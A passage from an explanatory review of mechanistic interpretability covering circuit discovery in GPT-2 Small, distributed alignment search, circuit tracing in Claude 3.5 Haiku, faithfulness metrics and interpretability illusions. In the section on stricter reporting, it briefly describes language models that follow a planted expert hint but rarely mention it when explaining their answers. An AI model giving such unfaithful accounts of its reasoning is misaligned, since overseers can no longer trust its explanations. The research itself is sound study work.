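| Induction | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | Pass the signal to the end of the sentence, turning the name movers' attention away from "John" |
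| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

Patching also helped establish what information the heads pass along. The signal about the repeated name might identify it as "John" or give the position of its first appearance. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which only the position differed. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Using outputs from sentences in which only the name differed lowered it by less than 8% as much. The signal from these earlier heads is therefore mostly about position.

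To test the whole circuit, the researchers mean-ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference was still 87% of the full model's. Averages over the task's own sentences would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, since all of those sentences repeat a name. The researchers left all the model's MLP layers running, so the 87% measures the circuit together with those layers, which process each position in the text separately. Without the MLP layers after the first, the model could not do the task.

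In another test, Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began copying the name instead. They found eight of these backup heads. A researcher who ran only this test would have badly underestimated the name movers' role. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, but they did not test this.

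If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both equally. This held for randomly chosen heads and for whole groups of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was missing something important. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads had come even closer to the full model's score than the 26-head circuit, and only these removal tests revealed how much more it lacked.

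Wang and colleagues also tested their account on new sentences. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the milk, the model wrongly preferred "John" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, and that their account does not fully explain what the heads do on them.

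### Causal abstraction

Wang and colleagues first located components and then described the algorithm those components carry out. In causal abstraction, the researcher instead starts by writing a small program that might explain the network's behaviour, then looks for activations that serve as the program's variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

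*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment inside a small network trained on a puzzle from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. One natural algorithm computes whether the left pair matches (*L*) and whether the right pair matches (*R*), then checks whether *L* equals *R*. The network answered every test item correctly, but a network using a different algorithm could have done the same.

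To test the algorithm, the researcher takes two inputs, called the base and the source. In the base, (A, A, B, B), both pairs match. In the source, (A, B, C, D), neither does. The answer to each is "true". The researcher then copies only *L*, which records whether the left pair matches, from the source into the base. *L* now records a mismatch while the right pair still matches, so the algorithm's answer changes to "false". If some activations in the network play the role of *L*, copying them from the source run into the base run should also change the network's answer to "false". This prediction is demanding because neither input gives "false" by itself.

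Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If 90 of 100 swaps come out as predicted, the IIA is 0.9. With only two possible answers, guessing gives about 0.5.

The hard part is finding the activations. A variable need not occupy its own neurons, as Geiger and colleagues show with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both its inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are 1. Its two hidden activations are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

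*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The network outputs "true" when *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. With inputs (0, 1), the activations are −0.34 and 0.94, so it outputs "false". With inputs (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28, so it outputs "true".

Suppose a researcher guesses that *h*₁ stores the first input, and so copies the value of *h*₁ from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run. The first input should now count as 1, making the answer "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false", and the hypothesis seems to fail. If the researcher first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly *x*₁. Copying that coordinate between the runs and rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers "true" as predicted. The hypothesis about the algorithm was right, but the first test failed because the researcher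 looked for the variable in the wrong place.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation *R*. It rotates a layer's activations *h* to get *z* = *Rh* and assigns some coordinates of *z* to the variable. It then takes those coordinates from the source and the others from the base, rotates the result back and lets the network finish its computation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that this amounts to activation patching in different coordinates. Training adjusts *R* so that the network's answers after many swaps match the algorithm's predictions, while the network's weights stay fixed. In the original method, researchers had to try different numbers of coordinates by hand, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns the number.

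On the puzzle about pairs, DAS reached an IIA of up to 1.00 in the network's first layer. A search over groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60, and the neuron-based alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. Geiger and colleagues also tried an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the final step. It also solves the puzzle perfectly, but its IIA was around 0.5. The swaps could therefore distinguish between two algorithms that give the same answers on every ordinary input.

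These scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and come from the same swaps that DAS trained on. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) scores the rotation on swaps held back from training, which is a better test of whether it generalizes. To check whether DAS itself could create the result, Geiger and colleagues ran it on random networks that could not solve the puzzle. The IIA did not rise above chance in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

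A description of a variable can be wrong even when its IIA is perfect. Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Using DAS, they found activations that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation split these activations almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The model was storing the two words' identities, and later layers could work out the relation from them. The same check failed to split the "left pair matches" variable in the puzzle network, which supports the claim that this network had computed the comparison.

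An alignment map is the function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. DAS allows only rotations. This restriction matters because Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), using unrestricted maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, reached an IIA of 100% on the Mary-and-John task in language models with random weights.

### From a reading to an experiment in Claude 3.5 Haiku

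GPT-2 Small and the puzzle network are tiny by current standards. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. The method first produces an interpretation of the network, then tests parts of that interpretation by intervening in the network.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding a layer's activations, it learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers from a small number of active features. The version for Haiku had 30 million features. They then replace the MLP layers with the transcoder to get a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original on only 50% of the test prompts. When studying a particular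 prompt, they therefore add correction terms that make the replacement's output match the original's exactly, and keep the attention weights fixed at their values in the original model.

With everything else fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an attribution graph, remove the weak ones and group similar features by hand. At this stage the graph is a post-hoc explanation, because it describes the replacement model and nobody has yet intervened on Haiku itself.

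In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their attribution graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin", as well as a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the graph, they pushed groups of features in the real model to negative values. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, as the graph predicted.

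The experimenters then tried a swap, using a set of "California" features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than suppression alone, since many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the state the experimenters had chosen.

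Another experiment tested whether Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph contained "rabbit" features that were already active at the line break, which suggested that the model had chosen the rhyme before starting the second line. Lindsey and colleagues then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly sampled poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem they also tried other positions, but only injection at the line break had an effect. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder had missed them or because the model does not always plan.

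Researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in the right language each time. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot", or the features for one language with those for another, also worked. The synonym swap took effect only when the features were set to around four times their natural strength. This shows that the model can use the English features in other languages, but at a strength that ordinary prompts would not produce.

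Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically by ablating features and comparing the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later.

The individual case studies are less strict tests. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust their explanation to fit the results. But they usually tried interventions at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Some agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic because the technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so they put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento". A graph can also predict the output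 correctly but get the intermediate steps wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model how the transcoder can represent a computation with many steps as a set of shorter ones.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Many of the failures involve attention. For example, Haiku picks option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to a feature that is active on the correct option, but does not show how the model identified that option as correct. Because the method takes the attention weights as given, it would have similar trouble with the circuit in GPT-2 Small, much of which directs the name movers' attention to "Mary".

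## What makes an explanation faithful, and how is that measured?

An explanation, such as a circuit or a heat map, can satisfy people without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge would have no reason for doubt.

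Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility, because they would need to understand the model already to recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject testing whether explanations help users make better decisions. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust answers with sensible-looking highlights more, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached those answers.

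Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Every explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find an input on which it is wrong. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and range of inputs. Researchers use several measures to answer this question.

### Tests that change the input

One kind of test deletes words. Suppose a model gives the review "A wonderful cast wasted on a thin plot" a 0.8 probability of being positive, and a heat map marks "wonderful" as the most important word. If deleting "wonderful" lowers the probability to 0.3, the drop of 0.5 is called comprehensiveness, and a large drop supports the heat map. Researchers measure sufficiency by keeping only the marked words. If "wonderful" alone gives 0.75, the probability has dropped by only 0.05, which also supports the heat map.

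However, a one-word review may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may reflect how it handles unfamiliar inputs. Madsen and colleagues make this objection to all the usual replacements for a deleted word, including zero vectors, random words and arbitrary masks. Deletion tests can also fail when two parts of the input provide the same information. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", deleting either one may change nothing, even though the model relies on both.

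In another test, called forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. The test is more demanding when they have to predict the output for an altered input. If a heat map shows that a classifier relies on grass to recognize cows, people should be able to predict that it will miss a cow on a beach. Their predictions need to be compared with those of people who have not seen the explanation, since people may guess correctly just by knowing the task.

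### Scoring a circuit

For circuits, researchers ablate components instead of deleting words, and "faithfulness" has the narrower meaning of how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a common formula that compares a score, such as the average logit difference, across the full model, the circuit alone, and the model with everything ablated.

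faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 1 and the circuit 3.7, faithfulness is 2.7/3 = 0.9.

To measure completeness, the researcher ablates the circuit, keeps everything else and applies the same formula. If the rest of the model scores 1.6, the result is 0.6/3 = 0.2. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can do the task. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reverses the scale with a score called "kill", which reaches 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every candidate component. The paper reports this score alongside faithfulness because a circuit may be able to do a task that the model can also do without that circuit. In GPT-2 Small, for example, backup heads took over when researchers ablated the name movers.

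Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. Without this requirement, the whole network would count as a perfect circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures minimality as the share of the model's connections that a circuit includes. The paper also compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all the random sets it was compared with. This check is useful but fairly easy to pass, because a random set of connections is unlikely to perform any task well.

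### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much these scores depend on the test. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole components, connections or paths
- what to replace the ablated values with
- at which word positions to ablate
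- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

The seven earlier studies they reviewed had used seven different combinations.

Miller and colleagues then retested the GPT-2 Small circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, which originally scored 87%. Other combinations of ablation choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, and replacing activations with values from another prompt instead of averages lowered it. The combination they thought best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output typically favored "Mary" by a larger margin than the full model's did.

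Even the order of averaging affected the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5 = 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. The original study used the first method, and the second would have given a substantially higher score. Scores on individual prompts also varied widely. A few reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's logit difference was close to zero.

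Some of these choices amount to asking different questions. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose weights come directly from a known program that calculates the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with identical information from another input, so the connection seems unnecessary. An earlier study had concluded that three automatic methods failed to recover the true circuit fully, but its reference circuit assumed zero ablation while the methods used resampling. When the reference circuit matched the methods' type of ablation, all three recovered it perfectly.

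Miller and colleagues therefore advise choosing the ablation to suit the question. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name next in the Mary-and-John sentence, and mean ablation suits one who takes that step for granted. This justifies differences in scores that come from the replacement value, but not those that come from the order of averaging.

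The metric can also give the wrong circuit a better score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by automatic methods, using KL divergence, which measures how far one set of next-word probabilities is from another. With resample ablation, the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well scored better in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The paper points out that ablation changes the conditions in which the remaining components operate.

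### A shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that standardizes these choices, specifying the models, the tasks, the metrics and the contrasting prompt that supplies the replacement values. This prompt partly defines the task. For instance, if it replaces a name with a random one, the benchmark tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random name.

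The benchmark also separates two goals that researchers had both called faithfulness. Some wanted to find the components that help a model do a task, while others wanted every component that affects the answer, including those that make it worse. GPT-2 Small's negative name movers lower the score of the correct name, so a circuit without them can outperform the full model, which satisfies the first goal but not the second.

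For each method, the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plots faithfulness against size. The area under this curve is larger when the circuits do the task well. The area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, called the circuit-model distance, grows with any departure from the full model, so its ideal value is 0. Methods that need large circuits do worse on both scores.

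Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to use a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task. On this model, the score is the probability that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so random guessing scores about 0.5. Attribution patching, which several of the methods use, estimates the effect of every patch from gradients instead of running each patch separately.

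| Method | Distance from GPT-2 Small (0 is best) | Score on the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, contrasting prompts | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, averages | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.71 |

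Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall on the benchmark's tasks. Methods using contrasting prompts had an advantage over those using averages because the benchmark also tests circuits with contrasting prompts. Exact patching did well on GPT-2 Small but worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest it may have done poorly there because they had to use fewer examples for it and because it tests connections one at a time.

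The information flow routes method looks for pairs of components where what one writes closely resembles what the other reads, without intervening on the model. Its distance on GPT-2 Small was much larger than that of the gradient methods, but it matched the benchmark's overall winner on the known circuit. A single small model is too little evidence for ranking methods. However, the results differ enough between the two columns that a low distance should not count as proof that a method has found the right circuit.

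The other half of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a variable in a model, and usually scores them by interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). One proposed variable is whether a 1 is carried in addition. If a researcher runs 17 + 25 but swaps in the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. With distributed alignment search (DAS), the swap had the expected effect in 65% of cases in the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in the best layer of Gemma-2 2B. The low scores could mean that DAS failed to find the carry or that the models add in some other way. DAS was the best method overall, while SAE features did no better than individual neurons.

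*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition that four teams entered. Some circuit scores improved when teams combined several methods or dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples. One team improved the variable scores with non-linear maps, but that gain needs checking on random networks, where unrestricted maps can also succeed.

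Neither half of the benchmark scores explanations of what a located component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such explanations, using models whose programs are known.

### Faithfulness as expected error

Méloux and colleagues, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, show that many of these measures have the same form. They treat an explanation *e* as a simplified model that can answer questions about the network, and score it by how wrong its answers are on average:

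*L*(*e*) = E[*D*(true answer, explanation's answer)]

*D* is the size of the error on one question, and E is the average over a stated distribution of questions. The researcher has to choose the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error.

| Measure | Question | Explanation's answer | Error *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Given these activations, does the photo contain a cow? | The probe's prediction | 0 if right, 1 if wrong |
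| Circuit faithfulness | What does the network output for this input? | The output with everything outside the circuit ablated | KL divergence |
| IIA | What does the network output after this swap? | The algorithm's output after the matching swap | 0 if right, 1 if wrong |

If a probe is right about 90 of 100 photos, then *L* = 0.1, and its accuracy is 1 − *L*. IIA is also 1 − *L*, but *L* is measured on questions about swaps. The probe's row includes nothing about the network's output. Méloux and colleagues describe citing probe accuracy as evidence of what the network computes as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim.

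Whether one explanation scores better than another can depend on the questions used to test them. Suppose a network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If every question is about the network's output for a given input, the circuit containing only B and the circuit containing both units each have an error of 0. Now suppose half the questions are of this kind, a quarter are about the output when A is set to 1, and a quarter are about the output when B is set to 1. When the input is 0 and A is set to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B outputs 0. If both inputs are equally common, that circuit's error is 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125, while the circuit with both units still has an error of 0.

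The framework does not determine which questions are right, so a researcher could choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. Méloux and colleagues require only that researchers declare their choice, so that readers can judge it. They also ask researchers to report the error of the best explanation they considered. If that error is high, no explanation of the kind the researchers allowed describes the network well.

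### Proposals for stricter reporting

In a November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues write that evaluation of these methods is still not standardised, and warn that many papers report results on carefully selected examples. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates probing, attention, SAEs and concept bottleneck models on whether their results are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and finds that none meets all three criteria. Several other papers from 2026 propose specific requirements.

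Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want every paper to state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. A numbered section in the main text would list the assumptions behind the claim. For each core assumption, the paper would include a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of the evidence that would count against it. It would also explain how its conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For the Mary-and-John circuit, the assumptions would be that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate other pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

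Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section on such assumptions, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text. A smaller audit provides better evidence because one person also searched the main texts of ten papers, and it found no such section either. However, a paper can test an assumption without having a section on it. The study of the Mary-and-John circuit checked whether the circuit was complete and reported that it was not.

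Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) would require each score to have a confidence interval and a statement of which inputs and interventions it covers. The simplest interval extends √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)) on either side of the score, where *n* is the number of tests and δ is the accepted chance of error. If 90 of 100 swaps succeed and δ is 0.05, the margin is 0.14, so the true IIA could be anywhere from 0.76 to 1. A margin of 0.02 would take about 4,600 swaps. Researchers often watch the results and stop when they look good, which makes ordinary intervals misleading, so Asiaee also provides intervals that remain valid whenever the researcher stops.

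In one of Asiaee's experiments, a simplified version of a digit classifier matched the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. Reporting either number without the swap rate would be misleading, even with a narrow interval around it. Asiaee's patching score also caps values at 100%, which would hide the kind of overshoot that Miller and colleagues found. Asiaee acknowledges that the method estimates a chosen metric more reliably but cannot show that the metric captures the mechanism.

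Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a control for each variable a paper claims to have found. The control should match the real intervention as closely as possible but contain no information about the variable. Language models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had picked a wrong option. This made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but they rarely mentioned the expert when explaining their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation producing the explanation still used the expert's choice.

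In one model, a direction in activation space predicted the expert's choice with an R² of 0.95. Editing activations along this direction changed the explanation's next-word probabilities more than editing along a comparable random direction did. Many researchers would accept that as evidence that the model uses the expert's choice, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the expert's choice is "not established", since the choice could affect the explanation through activations that the experiment did not test.

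The same standard would require researchers to check that the real and control edits are equally large and to choose where to intervene before seeing results. The Claude 3.5 Haiku case studies would not meet the second condition because they usually reported the layer with the largest effect.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for enough detail about interventions, thresholds, data and code for an outsider to recompute the results. Where models with known mechanisms exist, a method would have to recover those mechanisms before researchers applied it to opaque models. An explanation would fail if it still held after researchers randomised the weights or labels. The letter-counting transformer shows that even a known mechanism provides a fair test only if the answer key and the method use the same kind of ablation.

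Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution, agreement and validity. Agreement requires the attribution to predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance. If it attributes 2 points of the output's logit to a word, removing that word should lower the logit by about 2. Validity requires the intervention to be of a kind that training has prepared the model for. Their model, Steerling-8B, was trained with masked words throughout, so masking a word is a valid way to remove it. For most other models, many common deletion tests would fail the validity condition regardless of their results.

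Even an attribution that meets both conditions can have a misleading label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The attribution could correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but the label would omit the gender information removed with it.

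## When do experiments inside a network mislead?

Suppose a classifier outputs "cow" if either its muzzle detector or its hoof detector is active. On a photo that shows both a muzzle and hooves, ablating either detector alone doesn't change the output, because the other is still active. A researcher who tests them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. The classifier misses the cow only when the researcher ablates both.

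Researchers call this redundancy, and language models have it too. In GPT-2 Small, backup heads began copying the name after researchers ablated the name movers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this "hydra effect" among the reasons ablations can fail to change a model's behaviour. These backups are harder to find than the hoof detector. They may do little until something else breaks, so recording activations on ordinary inputs may not reveal them.

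Ablating components in groups can expose redundancy, but the number of groups grows quickly. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Copying activations in can work better than removing them. When two cow detectors are redundant, copying either one's activation from a cow photo into a run on an empty meadow is enough to produce "cow".

### More than one explanation

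Redundancy can also let incompatible explanations pass the same test. If every test photo shows both a muzzle and hooves, a circuit with only the muzzle detector reproduces all the classifier's answers, and so does a circuit with only the hoof detector. Someone who found one of these circuits would have no reason to suspect that the other exists.

*Dead Salmons* uses "overdetermination" for cases like this, where several mechanisms in the network are each sufficient for the behaviour. Underspecification means that the observations are too limited to choose between explanations. For example, two probes might predict "cow" equally well on the training photos, one from the animal's outline and the other from its colouring, but disagree about an unusually coloured cow. The paper links underspecification mainly to probes, attribution and SAEs, and overdetermination mainly to ablation, circuits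 and swaps.

Either problem can make an explanation non-identifiable. An explanation is identifiable if it has a lower error than every other explanation the researcher allows, given the questions asked and the measure of error used. Researchers may choose to ignore some differences between explanations, such as a rotation of the coordinates. More data of the same kind does not help. Another thousand photos with both muzzle and hooves would leave the two cow circuits tied, but a photo of only the cow's head or only its legs would rule one of them out.

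*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counted how many explanations fit a network equally well, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The search found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and 45,543 ways of interpreting those circuits as combinations of logic gates, an average of about 536 per circuit. The opposite strategy, which starts from an algorithm and looks for neurons that implement it, found 159 mappings that passed the causal test perfectly.

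One circuit can have many interpretations. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when neither input is 1, 0.5 when only one is, and 1 when both are. The unit computes OR if 0.5 counts as "on" and AND if it counts as "off". The activations do not determine which reading is right, and each further unit can multiply the number of possible readings.

Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. The problem also appeared in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. These networks are tiny, and nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model. But the trend with size gives no reason to expect the problem to be smaller in language models.

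Preferring simple explanations only partly solves this. According to *Dead Salmons*, many incompatible circuits remain even after researchers require both faithfulness and minimality. If two units hold identical copies of the input and either is enough to produce the output, a circuit with the first unit is as simple as one with the second.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that someone who only wants to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation. But claiming that a network has learned a particular algorithm does require one, or at least evidence against the alternatives. *Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers who cannot single out one explanation report all those that fit.

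### The subspace illusion

The experiments discussed so far have been uninformative. Experiments can also give a positive result for something the network does not do, especially when researchers patch a direction in activation space instead of a whole component.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a small network that outputs the number it receives. For an input *x*, its three hidden activations are (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃. The input reaches the output through *h*₃, because *h*₁ has a weight of 0 and *h*₂ is always 0. The middle activation, *h*₂, is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but the output would change if it were not.

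The input 1 gives activations (1, 0, 1), and the input 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher copies the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the second run into the first. The two runs differ by 4 in *h*₁ and not at all in *h*₂, and the patch splits this difference equally, adding 2 to each. The activations become (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had copied *h*₃. The patch works by moving half of the difference in *h*₁, which does not affect the output, into *h*₂, which does but is normally zero. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses this direction to carry the input to the output.

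Makelov and colleagues then found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the task about Mary and John. S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about the position of the repeated name. Between these two groups of heads is an MLP layer that the original circuit study had found unimportant. It computes 3,072 hidden activations, and an output matrix turns them into the 768 numbers the layer adds to the residual stream. The matrix therefore has a nullspace of at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes to the activations within it have no effect on anything later.

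The experimenters used DAS to find a direction in this layer that seemed to carry the position signal. They copied it between pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, which should make the model prefer the repeated name, "John". They did the same with a direction in the residual stream. In the table, a fall of 100% means that the model has no preference between the names on average.

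| Activations copied | Fall in preference for "Mary" | Answers that became "John" |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its nullspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying one direction had a far larger effect than copying the entire layer that contains it. Removing the part of the direction that later layers cannot read eliminated most of the effect, when it should have made little difference. The residual-stream direction passed the same check. A direction calculated from the name movers' attention, without DAS, also worked, which independently supported the residual-stream direction.

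The same illusion can affect model editing, where researchers change a weight matrix slightly to overwrite a fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, which would explain how earlier researchers edited facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

### Is it an illusion?

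Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that real representations will usually overlap with the nullspace of the next layer, because nothing forces a network's activations to vary only in directions the next layer reads. On their view, the network's ordinary geometry explains why a direction can lose its effect when its nullspace part is removed.

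The nullspace check can reject a correct answer, as it does for *h*₃ in the small network. Part of this direction also lies in the nullspace. Without that part, a patch that should have raised the output from 1 to 5 raised it only to 1.8.

That number depends on a scaling choice. Wu and colleagues left the remaining piece of the direction shorter than 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1. After rescaling, the remaining pieces of *h*₃ and the illusory direction both restore the output to 5. Without rescaling, the illusory direction does better than *h*₃, bringing the output to 2.6. Neither version of the check distinguishes the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in their toy example, since rotating the hidden activations would make the illusory direction the faithful one. They think real transformers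 are different because such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2 Small. The model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time, so they interpret an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They had seen an IIA of around 85% in another language model. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in logits because several components often share a signal. Three components that each moved the preference halfway could change the answer together, even if none could alone.

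The reply is convincing for this example, since a researcher who required a high IIA would have discarded the MLP direction. But it works as a general defence only if spurious variables have low IIA, and later work found many that do not.

### Any algorithm in any network

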